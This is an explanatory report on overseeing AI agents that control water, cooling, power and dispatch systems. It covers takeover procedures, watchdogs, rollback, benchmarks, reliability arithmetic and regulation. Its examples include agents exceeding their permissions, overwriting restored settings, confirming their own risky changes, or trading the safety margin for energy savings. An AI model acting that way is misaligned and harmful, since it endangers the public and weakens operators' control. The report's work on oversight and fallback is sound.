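Suppose another town's tank also holds 1,000 cubic metres and supplies a steady 200 cubic metres an hour. One evening all pumping stops, and someone has to restart the pumps on site. If *V* is the size of the tank, *f* the fraction that is full and *q* the demand, the water lasts

t = *fV*/*q*.

A tank that is 60% full lasts three hours, so a crew that needs two hours to reach the site and start the pumps has an hour to spare. If an agent has been saving energy by keeping the tank at 30%, the water lasts only an hour and a half, and the tank is empty for half an hour before pumping resumes. During that time, dirty water may seep into pipes that have lost their pressure, and the utility may have to flush and test them before people can drink from the taps again.

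The same formula gives the lowest safe level. To last two hours, the tank has to be at least 40% full. If half an hour passes before anyone notices the fault, the minimum rises to 50%. If the utility also wants 200 cubic metres left for firefighting, the minimum rises to 70%, and even the tank at 60% would be too low.

The agent will keep the tank above this minimum only if a developer has entered it as an operating limit.

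### Taking over a running process

A takeover has five steps:

1. Detect the fault.
2. Block new commands from the agent.
3. Hold the present settings or restore known good ones.
4. Hand over to the fallback without a sudden jump.
5. Confirm the state of the process from independent readings.

Staff have to block the agent before they restore the old settings, or the agent may overwrite them a few minutes later. They also have to cancel commands that the agent has already sent. The pump agent writes a schedule for the next 24 hours, so the pump controller could go on following a bad schedule for most of a day after the agent has stopped. Staff therefore have to delete the schedule as well as withdraw the agent's credential.

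Holding the present settings gives staff time to think, but only if the process is stable. If the pumps are off and the tank is emptying, staff need to restore settings that worked before. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep a record of a known good state for this purpose. Settings that were good last night may be wrong today, for example if a pump has since gone out for repair.

The handover itself can cause a disturbance. Many conventional controllers calculate their command as

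*u* = *Ke* + *I*,

where *e* is the gap between the setpoint and the reading, *K* sets how strongly the controller reacts to the gap, and *I* is a correction that builds up for as long as the gap lasts. Suppose an agent is running a wastewater blower at 70% of full speed. The oxygen level is 1.5 milligrams per litre against a setpoint of 2, so *e* is 0.5. If *K* is 20 and *I* is still 30 from the last time the conventional controller was in charge, its first command will be 20 × 0.5 + 30, or 40%. The blower will slow down sharply just when the bacteria need more air.

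To prevent this, the software sets *I* to 60 at the handover, a technique engineers call bumpless transfer. The first command is then 70%, the same as the agent's last one, and the controller adjusts the speed gradually from there.

For the last step, staff need evidence that doesn't come from the agent or the controller. A screen may show a pump as running only because the controller has sent it a start command. A flow meter on the pipe, or a person standing beside the pump, can confirm that water is moving.

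### Silence and lost signals

An agent may also fail by going silent. A watchdog timer is a countdown that runs outside the agent and restarts whenever the agent sends a message. If the messages stop, the countdown reaches zero and the fallback takes over.

An agent that recalculates every five minutes might have a 12-minute timer, which would run out after two consecutive missed messages but not after one. The tank would lose 40 cubic metres in those 12 minutes, which is acceptable. An overloaded power line might disconnect long before the timer ran out, so the line needs faster protection.

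A watchdog detects when an agent stops sending messages, but not when the messages are wrong. An agent with a stuck level sensor can send well-formed but wrong schedules on time all night. The code that sends the messages may also keep running after the code that calculates the schedule has frozen. Developers can reduce this second problem by making each message depend on a new calculation from fresh readings.

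Engineers also have to decide what each piece of equipment does when it loses its signal. The right default depends on the process:

| Equipment | Possible default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater blower | Run at a fixed, fairly high speed | Extra air wastes electricity, but too little harms treatment |
| Pumps that fill a tank | Start and stop by a local level switch | Staying off would empty the tank, and staying on would overfill it |
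| Chlorine injector | Keep the last safe dose in proportion to the measured flow | Too much and too little are both dangerous |
| Switch on a power line | Stay in its present position | Opening it would move the load to other lines |

### When to return to conventional control

Operators can decide in advance when to take over from the agent. CISA and its partners tell operators to set thresholds for defaulting back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. They also want a mechanism that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They give no figures for the thresholds, because these depend on the process. For the tank, a utility might choose a level below 50%, two missed messages, or any attempt by the agent to write to something outside its permissions.

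A more sensitive threshold catches more faults but causes more unnecessary takeovers. Suppose the agent is faulty in one hour out of 1,000, and an automatic test detects 95% of faulty hours but raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy ones. In 1,000 hours, the test will raise on average about ten false alarms and slightly less than one correct alarm. That many false alarms is tolerable if the fallback works well and the handover is smooth. If each takeover disrupts the plant, staff will be tempted to switch the test off.

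The guidance also warns that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. Operators should include these in their existing safety and incident plans, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. A plant can be left without a controller if the agent has withdrawn and the conventional controller has not yet been cleared to start. It can also end up with two controllers that keep reversing each other's commands. The agencies recommend an inventory of everything that relies on the AI, which would help staff see what else will stop when they switch it off.

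### Google's cooling controller and its successor

An early agent with a planned way to switch it off ran the cooling in Google's data centres, where servers can overheat if the cooling fails. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced software that recommended cooling settings. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let a new version apply the settings itself. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) quotes a DeepMind founder's claim that no autonomous industrial control system had operated at this scale before.

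*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and discarded low-confidence actions. It checked the best remaining action against a list of safety constraints and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own constraints.

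If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also turn off AI control at any time and return to the site's ordinary rules. Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which reduced the energy savings, but the AI still cut cooling energy by about 30% on average.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor in more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, a supplier of building controls, for three months each at a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. It cut energy use by about 9% and 13%, respectively.

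A conventional set of rules controlled the cooling by default, and the plant accepted the agent's settings only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce any action. Either side could also end AI control by hand. The agent could then resume only when Trane flipped the switch again, which made a person look at the problem first.

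Control sometimes returned to the conventional rules even though the building was not in danger. The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings, and these sometimes conflicted and left it no permitted action. The conventional rules also broke some of the constraints at times, partly because the team had made the constraints too strict. A fallback can therefore break the same constraints that led to the agent being switched off.

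When Luo and colleagues compared the controllers, they discarded two hours of data after each handover so that the effects of one controller would not count towards the other's results. An operator who takes over a cooling plant may similarly have to deal with the effects of the agent's earlier decisions for some time.

A temperature sensor in a chiller, the machine that cools the water, read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at the permitted maximum of 45°F. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor during a takeover but kept the agent's last setting, the water would come out at 47°F, above the limit. Staff who take over an agent's settings need to know which faults it was compensating for.

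Neither publication reports how often control went back to the conventional rules, and both come from the companies that built the systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the later evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) also describes a similar system at the network sites of TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, where cooling uses about 40% of the energy. An overheated site could interrupt phone service, so the handover matters more there than in a shopping centre.

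### Undoing changes to computer systems

The fallback for an agent that administers computers usually includes rollback, returning a system to an earlier version. Rollback works best for settings. If an agent changes a firewall rule and cuts the control room off from the plant, an administrator can restore the old rule, provided somebody saved it and the administrator can still reach the firewall.

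Some network equipment uses a timer to guard against loss of access. It applies a new configuration for perhaps ten minutes, then restores the old one unless someone confirms the change. The confirmation has to come from a person or program that has tested the connection from the control room, because an agent that confirmed its own changes could make permanent one that had cut the operators off.

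Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave a system in a worse state than if the agent had finished the task or never started it. Suppose the electricity company's agent is moving 10,000 fault records to a new database and deleting each one from the old one as it goes. An administrator stops it after 6,000. Dispatchers who open either database now see a plausible but incomplete list. A database can prevent this with a transaction, which treats the whole move as a single change and either completes or cancels it. A task that also involves a phone app and a supplier's system is much harder to cancel cleanly.

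Rollback, like restoring an old backup, can remove good changes along with bad ones. A separate log of changes lets administrators put the good ones back, but the dispatchers have to wait while someone decides which changes were good.

Other effects lie outside the computers. If an agent wrongly marks a power line as clear and the control room switches it on, correcting the record won't help a crew that was working on the line. If the agent texts 20,000 customers that their water is unsafe, the company can send a correction, but some people won't read it. Operators can make more actions reversible by delaying them. For example, software can hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it, or hold a mass message for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it.

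The operator may also need to roll back the agent itself after a faulty update. This is possible only if the supplier keeps the previous version available, so the contract should require that.

### Crews, drills and manual skill

Manual operation can restore a service quickly when enough people can reach the equipment and know how to use it. In December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power returned within about six hours. They faced the same problem as an operator whose AI agent has made remote control unreliable, although no agent was involved in the attack.

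Other services are too complex to run by hand. Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* reports that Southwest Airlines cancelled more than 15,000 flights in December 2022 after its crew scheduling system failed for several days. The airline still had aircraft and crews, but people evidently could not match them by hand fast enough.

In other cases, operators choose to stop. CybersecAsia notes that the operators of the Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline, shut it down as a precaution in 2021 after ransomware struck the company's IT systems. A fuel pipeline, unlike a water supply, can safely stop for a few days, though drivers may have to queue for petrol.

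The number of crews matters as much as their speed. Suppose a utility has 12 pumping stations, each with a tank like the one in the earlier example, and three crews that each need two hours per visit. If one station fails, a crew reaches it in time to save a tank that is 60% full. If a faulty update stops all 12, the crews save three tanks in the first two hours. They finish at the next three after four hours, but the remaining nine tanks ran dry an hour earlier, and nine towns have lost their water. A level switch at each station would do more to prevent this than another crew, as long as the pumps still have power and the switch doesn't depend on the faulty update.

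Staff may also have lost the skill to run the process, as Bainbridge warned. An operator can test this with a night drill, run by whoever is on call and without the agent's screens. The most useful result is the time from the alarm until water flows. If this is three hours rather than two, the minimum level in the tank has to rise from 40% to 60%.

The conventional automation needs to be run regularly too, because its settings go out of date while the agent is in control. In the cooling experiments, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the conventional rules to compare them fairly, which also meant that the fallback ran every other day. The fallback at the French wastewater plants also runs often, since the AI there is off 42% of the time.

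Using the fallback regularly need not reduce energy savings much. If an agent saves 13% of the energy, switching it off for one day in every 14 lowers the average saving to about 12%. This tests the fallback automation, but staff don't learn to start a pump by hand, so the utility still needs the drills.

### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In February 2026 the consultancy Gartner predicted that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its press release (Gartner, 2026) gives the example of a model that mistakes ordinary demand on a power grid for instability and disconnects whole regions unnecessarily. Wam Voster, the analyst responsible, expects the cause to be something like "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" rather than an attack.

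Gartner calls for a safe override mode, or "kill-switch", that only authorised operators can use. It also recommends testing changes on a full simulated copy of the system, monitoring the AI in real time, and being able to roll changes back. An override is sensible, but in the release Gartner doesn't explain what should control the process afterwards. For the tank, a switch that only stops the agent would leave the pumps off. The switch has to hand control to something that can start them, and someone authorised to use the switch has to be on shift.

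As published, Gartner's forecast is an expert's opinion. The release gives no method or probability for it and doesn't define a shutdown, though it refers clients to a longer report that may contain more.

CybersecAsia, a trade publication, objects that Gartner's prediction appeared in a press release, not a formal study. It also cites critics who say such predictions exaggerate the role of AI and neglect how companies manage it. One of them, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, blames poor management of the accounts that automated software uses, which can let a single misconfiguration spread. His company sells products for managing accounts, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Gartner also blames misconfiguration, which better management of accounts and changes can help prevent, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

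Several consultants interviewed for Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026) share Gartner's concern. Matt Morris of Ghostline Strategies worries that an AI may dismiss slow drift in a pressure valve's readings as noise, where an experienced manager would see a warning. Bob Wilson of Info-Tech Research Group wants companies to control who can change an AI's settings and how quickly they can reverse a change. Another consultant calls the risk extremely likely, but none of them gives a figure or a method either.

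Gartner (2021) had made a similar forecast, that attackers would have used operational technology to harm or kill people by 2025. TechTarget's *Gartner* names Voster as the author of that research too. The deadline has passed, but Gartner does not seem to have published an assessment of whether the prediction came true.

It could be just as hard to tell whether the new forecast has come true. The air traffic stoppage of November 2026, which the FAA's administrator blamed partly on an improper configuration, makes Gartner's scenario plausible but doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk. If an agent had made the configuration change, the companies involved would probably have disputed the cause just as L3Harris and HPE did.

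## Testing before deployment and legal duties

An operator can test an agent before giving it control of anything. Tests usually begin in a simulation and move towards the real equipment in stages, so that early mistakes do no harm. An agent that passes may still fail dangerously, because such failures can be too rare to show up in any practical test. The law also imposes some duties, though legislators wrote most of the relevant rules without AI agents in mind.

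### From simulation to limited authority

A water utility whose agent schedules three pumps for a hilltop tank can test the agent in a simulation, where it sends its schedules to a model of the tank instead of the pump controller. The utility can replay years of recorded demand and add events that the records don't contain, such as a burst main during a heatwave. The test's value depends on how accurate the model is. If pumps in the model always start on command, for example, the test won't show how the agent responds when one fails to start.

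Hardware testing replaces part of the model with real devices. Engineers connect the actual pump controller and float switch to a computer that simulates the tank. This can expose mismatches that do not appear in a pure simulation. For example, if the agent writes its schedule in summer time and the controller stays on winter time all year, every pump will start an hour late. On an evening of high demand, that delay would leave the tank 150 cubic metres short.

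Next, the agent can run in shadow mode, alongside the operators but without control. It receives live readings and writes schedules that nobody carries out, and staff compare them with their own decisions. This comparison can make the agent look safer than it is, because the readings reflect what the operators did. Suppose the agent would have left the pumps off at two o'clock, but the operator ran them. At three, the agent sees 150 cubic metres more water than its own decision would have left, which makes its next schedule look safer. The utility therefore also needs a simulation to track the water level that the agent's own decisions would have produced.

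Finally, the utility gives the agent limited authority. The agent might control one pump on weekdays, while the tank is above 800 cubic metres and an operator is present. The utility should decide beforehand what the agent must achieve before it gets more authority. Otherwise the utility may expand that authority because it is convenient, which was part of the reason Google gave its cooling software more control.

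### PowerAgentBench

Researchers have begun to publish shared tests, or benchmarks, for the simulation stage. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find the most dangerous failures on a power grid. It goes beyond the single-failure rule by having two components fail at once. The IEEE 39-bus network has 46 lines and transformers that could fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs.

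The agent may simulate only 80 pairs before it reports the 20 it considers worst. A hidden evaluator has simulated all 1,035. It credits a reported pair only if the agent also simulated it, so a lucky guess scores nothing. Mylonas and colleagues tested four language models and several simple scripts on eight versions of the network, each with different demand and generation.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported | Severity of the worst pair simulated, compared with the true worst |
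|---|---|---|
| Script that tries the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Script that mixes three ranking methods | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% | 83% |

A script with one simple rule beat every language model. GPT-5.5 was the best model, but its score varied far more between versions of the network than the script's did. Its 96% in the last column is only three points above the 93% reached by random choice.

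The log of each run shows why the weaker models did badly. Command-R simulated 13% of the worst pairs but usually stopped without submitting a report. Mistral-Nemo used only about a third of its simulations and repeated some of them. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer by changing the output of its power stations, although they had a tool for this. A script that changed the output reduced the average severity of the 20 worst pairs by 7.7%.

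Mylonas and colleagues do not present this as a final ranking of models. The calculation leaves out voltages, and newer models may do better. Still, for this job, a grid operator would do well to use the script for the search and the agent, if at all, to explain the results.

A companion benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), covers the seconds after a disturbance. It gave agents a faulty computer model of a solar power plant that failed all eight of its quality tests. The agent had five attempts and could change only four control settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten of their runs, usually with one change, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in nine. Software outside the agent enforced the four-setting limit, so the results apply to an agent with narrow authority.

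In the second task, agents read a list of ten short circuits, used records of earlier simulations to estimate how severe each would be, simulated the three they rated most severe and tested remedies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 completed every run, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 completed 90%, and Haiku 4.5 completed 70%. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, completed none. A run counted as complete if the agent went through all the stages without breaking the rules. Zhang and colleagues scored separately whether it picked the right three short circuits.

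*PowerBench* (2026) tests how well agents analyse records from power equipment. Frontier models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled when the answer depended on several. Many failures came after the agent had already retrieved the evidence it needed, so more data would not have helped. The records are synthetic, and a language model helped to generate them.

### The US government's testbed

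A benchmark compares models on a fixed task, but an operator also needs to know what happens when the same model gets a new instruction or tool. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and operational technology. It extends Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models used in energy operations and planning that the department introduced that April (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026).

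The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two testing methods. In configuration transfer, testers change one part of the set-up, such as the prompt or a tool, and measure the effect. This could show, for example, that an agent's priorities depend on the wording of its prompt. In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the agent fails. For the pump agent, they might raise evening demand step by step until the tank falls below its reserve.

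Limit discovery is more useful to an operator than a pass mark because it shows how far normal conditions are from the point of failure. The department offers the testbed to utilities and technology suppliers, among others. Its announcement includes no results, so it isn't yet evidence that any agent is safe.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails dangerously at a constant average rate of *r* times an hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure is

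P = e^(−*rT*).

If the true failure rate were *r* per hour, the probability P of a clean record over *T* hours would fall to 5% when *rT* reached the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3. A tester therefore needs about 3/*r* hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets limits for *r* at four safety integrity levels. For functions that work continuously, it expresses these limits as dangerous failures per hour.

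| Safety integrity level | Rate must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 10⁻⁵ an hour | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ an hour | 3 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ an hour | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 (strictest) | 10⁻⁸ an hour | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A single dangerous failure during the test raises the testing time required for level 1 from 34 years to 54. Engineers can avoid testing a simple relay for this long because they know how often its parts fail and can work through every way it might go wrong, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

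Running many units at once collects the hours faster. A hundred pump agents would collect 300,000 hours in 125 days, though that period might not include a winter. If the French wastewater software is in control 58% of the time at each of its 200 or more plants, the fleet accumulates 300,000 hours of control in under four months. The fleet could be a valuable source of evidence, but Abitbol and colleagues did not count dangerous failures.

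The same arithmetic applies to tests that count cases instead of hours. After *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. The Claude agents that Xia tested caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests with falsified data, which gives a limit of 1.7%. Xia uses a slightly stricter method and reports 2.1%, or about one unsafe request in 48. In the solar task, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

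### Updates and changed conditions

The calculation holds only if the agent in service is the one that was tested. If a supplier replaces the underlying model every three months, one unit runs for only about 2,190 hours on each version. Even if it runs that long without a failure, the utility cannot rule out a rate of one dangerous failure a month. It would need 137 units running without a failure to reach 300,000 hours before the next update.

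The utility can rerun the old tests on each new version, but this shows only that the new version handles those cases. It can also refuse updates, but only until the supplier stops offering the old model. Changing the agent's prompt or tools raises the same problem, since its performance depends on these as well.

Operating conditions can change while the software stays the same. If severe cold makes up 0.1% of a 300,000-hour test, the agent has run in it for only 300 hours. A test with no failures supports a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour on average, but only below 1% an hour in severe cold. A week of such weather lasts 168 hours, so the test gives little evidence about whether the agent would get through it. It gives none about how the agent would handle equipment that the utility installs later.

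Al-Refai and colleagues want agents to be certified under graded schemes like those in aviation and car safety, where more dangerous functions need stronger evidence. This would help an operator decide how much testing to demand, but it would not shorten the time needed to collect 34 years of evidence.

### Evidence from limits and protection

An operator has less to prove about the agent when its authority is limited and independent protection is in place. The pump agent writes 144 on-or-off values a day, which allows about 2 × 10⁴³ schedules, too many to test. But engineers can work out the worst ones, such as every pump off before the evening peak or every pump on with the tank full, and make sure the equipment survives them. They should also limit how often a pump may start, because a schedule that switches it on and off all day could wear it out without emptying the tank.

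A backup such as a float switch directly reduces how much testing the agent needs. Suppose the utility can accept an empty tank once in 100 years. If the agent worked alone, showing that it met this limit would take 300 years of operation without a failure. But if the agent makes a dangerous mistake at most once a year, and the float switch fails to start the pumps at most once in 100 attempts, the tank will run dry at most about once in 100 years. Three failure-free years are enough to support the agent's figure, and 12 pumping stations could complete them in three months. The switch would need about 300 successful tests.

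The switch would give much less protection if one fault could both disable it and mislead the agent. If one in ten of the agent's mistakes happened during such a fault, the tank could run dry once in ten years. Staff therefore need to test the switch in the conditions that mislead the agent.

Similarly, under IEC 61508, designers may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour for a controller they have not built as a safety system, however well it has performed. Any further reduction in risk must come from other measures. Sharma and Pursiainen point to a more recent technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which discusses using non-AI safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

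### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most extensive law that could apply to these agents. It sorts AI systems by their intended use, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and aviation come mainly under separate EU safety legislation.

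The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to manage the system's risks, document it, test it for accuracy and robustness, and monitor it after sale. For critical infrastructure, the provider may carry out the required assessment itself, with no outside examiner. A substantial modification, which could include a supplier's replacement of the underlying model, requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

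The Act also requires human oversight. Sharma and Pursiainen note that it doesn't prohibit full automation, but people must be able to oversee a high-risk system and deal with its effects. Where appropriate, the system must have built-in limits that it can't override. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These people may still miss a bad command, as the experiments on approval fatigue showed.

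An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already in service is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

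### Whether an optimising agent is a safety component

Which systems the legal duties cover depends largely on the term "safety component". Recital 55 of the 2024 text describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people's health and safety and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It excludes components meant only for cybersecurity.

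On this description, most of the agents in service would fall outside the high-risk list:

| Software | Its main purpose | Safety component under recital 55? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors water pressure for danger | Protection | Yes |
| AI that checks another agent's commands for unsafe effects | Protection | Probably |
| Agent that schedules pumps or aeration | Lower cost | Probably not |
| Agent that administers a dispatch database | Keeping records available | Probably not |
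| Agent that doses chlorine | Treatment, which also protects health | Unclear |

Chlorine disinfection directly protects people, but a water treatment plant also needs it to function. Recital 55 of the EU AI Act seems to exclude systems the service can't function without from its definition of safety components. An AI that checks an agent's commands could therefore face stricter rules than the agent that issues them.

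The Act's own definition, in Article 3, is wider because it also includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A chlorine agent would easily fit this definition, and a pump agent might fit if an empty tank could leave a hospital or fire crew without water. A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so a court might well follow the wider definition. The narrower reading is more convincing for ordinary cost-saving software with reliable protection around it, because a mistake there would usually only waste money.

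An agent that administers computers is harder to classify because its intended purpose may be as broad as "resolve help-desk tickets". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the Act's approach can easily fail for systems that act and adapt by themselves, partly because it classifies them by intended use. The electricity company might buy an agent for office work and later connect it to the dispatch server. If that use made the agent high-risk, the Act could treat the company as the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

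Other EU laws do not depend on whether the agent counts as a safety component. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists a 2022 directive, usually called NIS2, that sets strict requirements for managing cyber risks in sectors such as energy, transport and healthcare. Under NIS2, the electricity company has to manage the cyber risk to its dispatch system.

### Binding rules and voluntary guidance in the United States

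The United States has binding reliability standards for the bulk power system, which covers large power stations and the main transmission network. NERC writes and enforces them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They mostly specify what the operator must achieve, so they apply whether a person or an agent does the work. For example, a transmission operator must assess the state of its system at least every 30 minutes, and NERC could penalise wrong equipment ratings even if an agent had entered them.

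Some of the standards restrict agents in practice. Operators must staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, which software can't obtain. An agent can still advise these people or carry out tasks under their responsibility. Operators must also test changes to the most critical control systems before putting them into service. But this test is meant to check that the change hasn't weakened the security controls, so an agent could pass it and still schedule power badly.

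Suhail Ahmad Rana, a specialist in AI governance and industrial security, has tried to fill this gap with the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E). Rana published the paper describing it in April 2026 on SSRN, which hosts research papers that may not have been peer reviewed. The framework has 111 controls in 11 risk domains and matches them to NERC's security standards and four other frameworks. It is meant to supplement NERC's standards.

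Rana, in *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure*, claims that no mandatory standard for the bulk power system covers a model's integrity, the detection of its drift or the influence of its output on operators. This seems right if it means that no standard mentions these things specifically. The operator is still responsible for the results, because it has to keep the grid within its limits. Rana also offers utilities advice on AI governance, and a count of controls doesn't show how many failures they would prevent.

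EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, is developing a risk framework, templates for evidence and open-source tools for assessing AI before utilities use it, through its *SAFERai* project. The framework would base each assessment on the consequences of the particular use and the AI's autonomy, which suits agents better than a single standard for all AI.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is advisory, as is their May 2026 guidance on agents. The December guidance warns that existing rules may require a record of how an AI reached its decisions, which can be hard to produce.

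Congress has so far concentrated on other matters, particularly energy affordability and power generation, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *AI in Energy Part 3 Legislative Landscape*. One bill would have created an AI research programme at the Department of Energy, and another concerns data centres' electricity use.

Montana has gone further with its Right to Compute Act of 2025. An organisation that deploys an AI system to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The policy is due after deployment, so the Act doesn't require a test beforehand. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The Act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing.

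### Great Britain

Great Britain has no general AI law like the EU's, and its energy regulator, Ofgem, relies on the existing rules for energy companies. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) is the second edition of its guidance on using AI within those rules. It cites an independent review of AI in the electricity networks, which found that wider use needs clear accountability, effective oversight and assurance in proportion to the risk.

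This avoids the dispute over safety components, because an electricity company remains responsible for its network whatever software it uses. But such guidance sets no fixed test for an agent to pass, so a company and Ofgem could disagree after an outage about whether the testing had been proportionate.

### Reporting an outage that an agent caused

If an agent's mistake cut off electricity to 60,000 customers for two hours, the network company would probably have to report it in all three jurisdictions, but mainly because of the effect on the service. The table lists some of the main rules.

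| Rule | Who reports | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The system's provider | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU NIS2 directive | The operator | The national cyber incident team or authority | 24 hours for an early warning |
| US Department of Energy, electricity emergencies | The electricity company | The department | One hour for the most serious events, six hours for others |
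| US Federal Communications Commission, telephone outages | The carrier | The commission | Two hours after discovering a large outage |
| British network and information systems rules of 2018 | The operator | The sector's authority, which for electricity includes Ofgem | 72 hours |

In the United States, a power company must report an outage to the Department of Energy within six hours if more than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour. It must report an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW or more within one hour if the loss lasts at least 15 minutes. If the event affects the bulk power system, the company may also have to notify the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

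Unlike the other rules, the EU AI Act requires the AI's provider to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A two-hour power cut might not count as irreversible, so it might not qualify unless somebody was seriously hurt or property was badly damaged. An operator that identifies a serious incident has to tell the provider immediately, and then the authority. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

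NIS2 is likely to cover more of these cases because losing a service or its data can count as an incident even without an attacker. It could therefore apply to an agent that deletes a dispatch database. The operator must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month.

A regulator may first learn from that final report that an agent was involved. The report's value depends on its evidence, because companies may dispute the cause, as they did after the AWS interruption and the air traffic stoppage. The EU AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and other operators would be wise to do the same.
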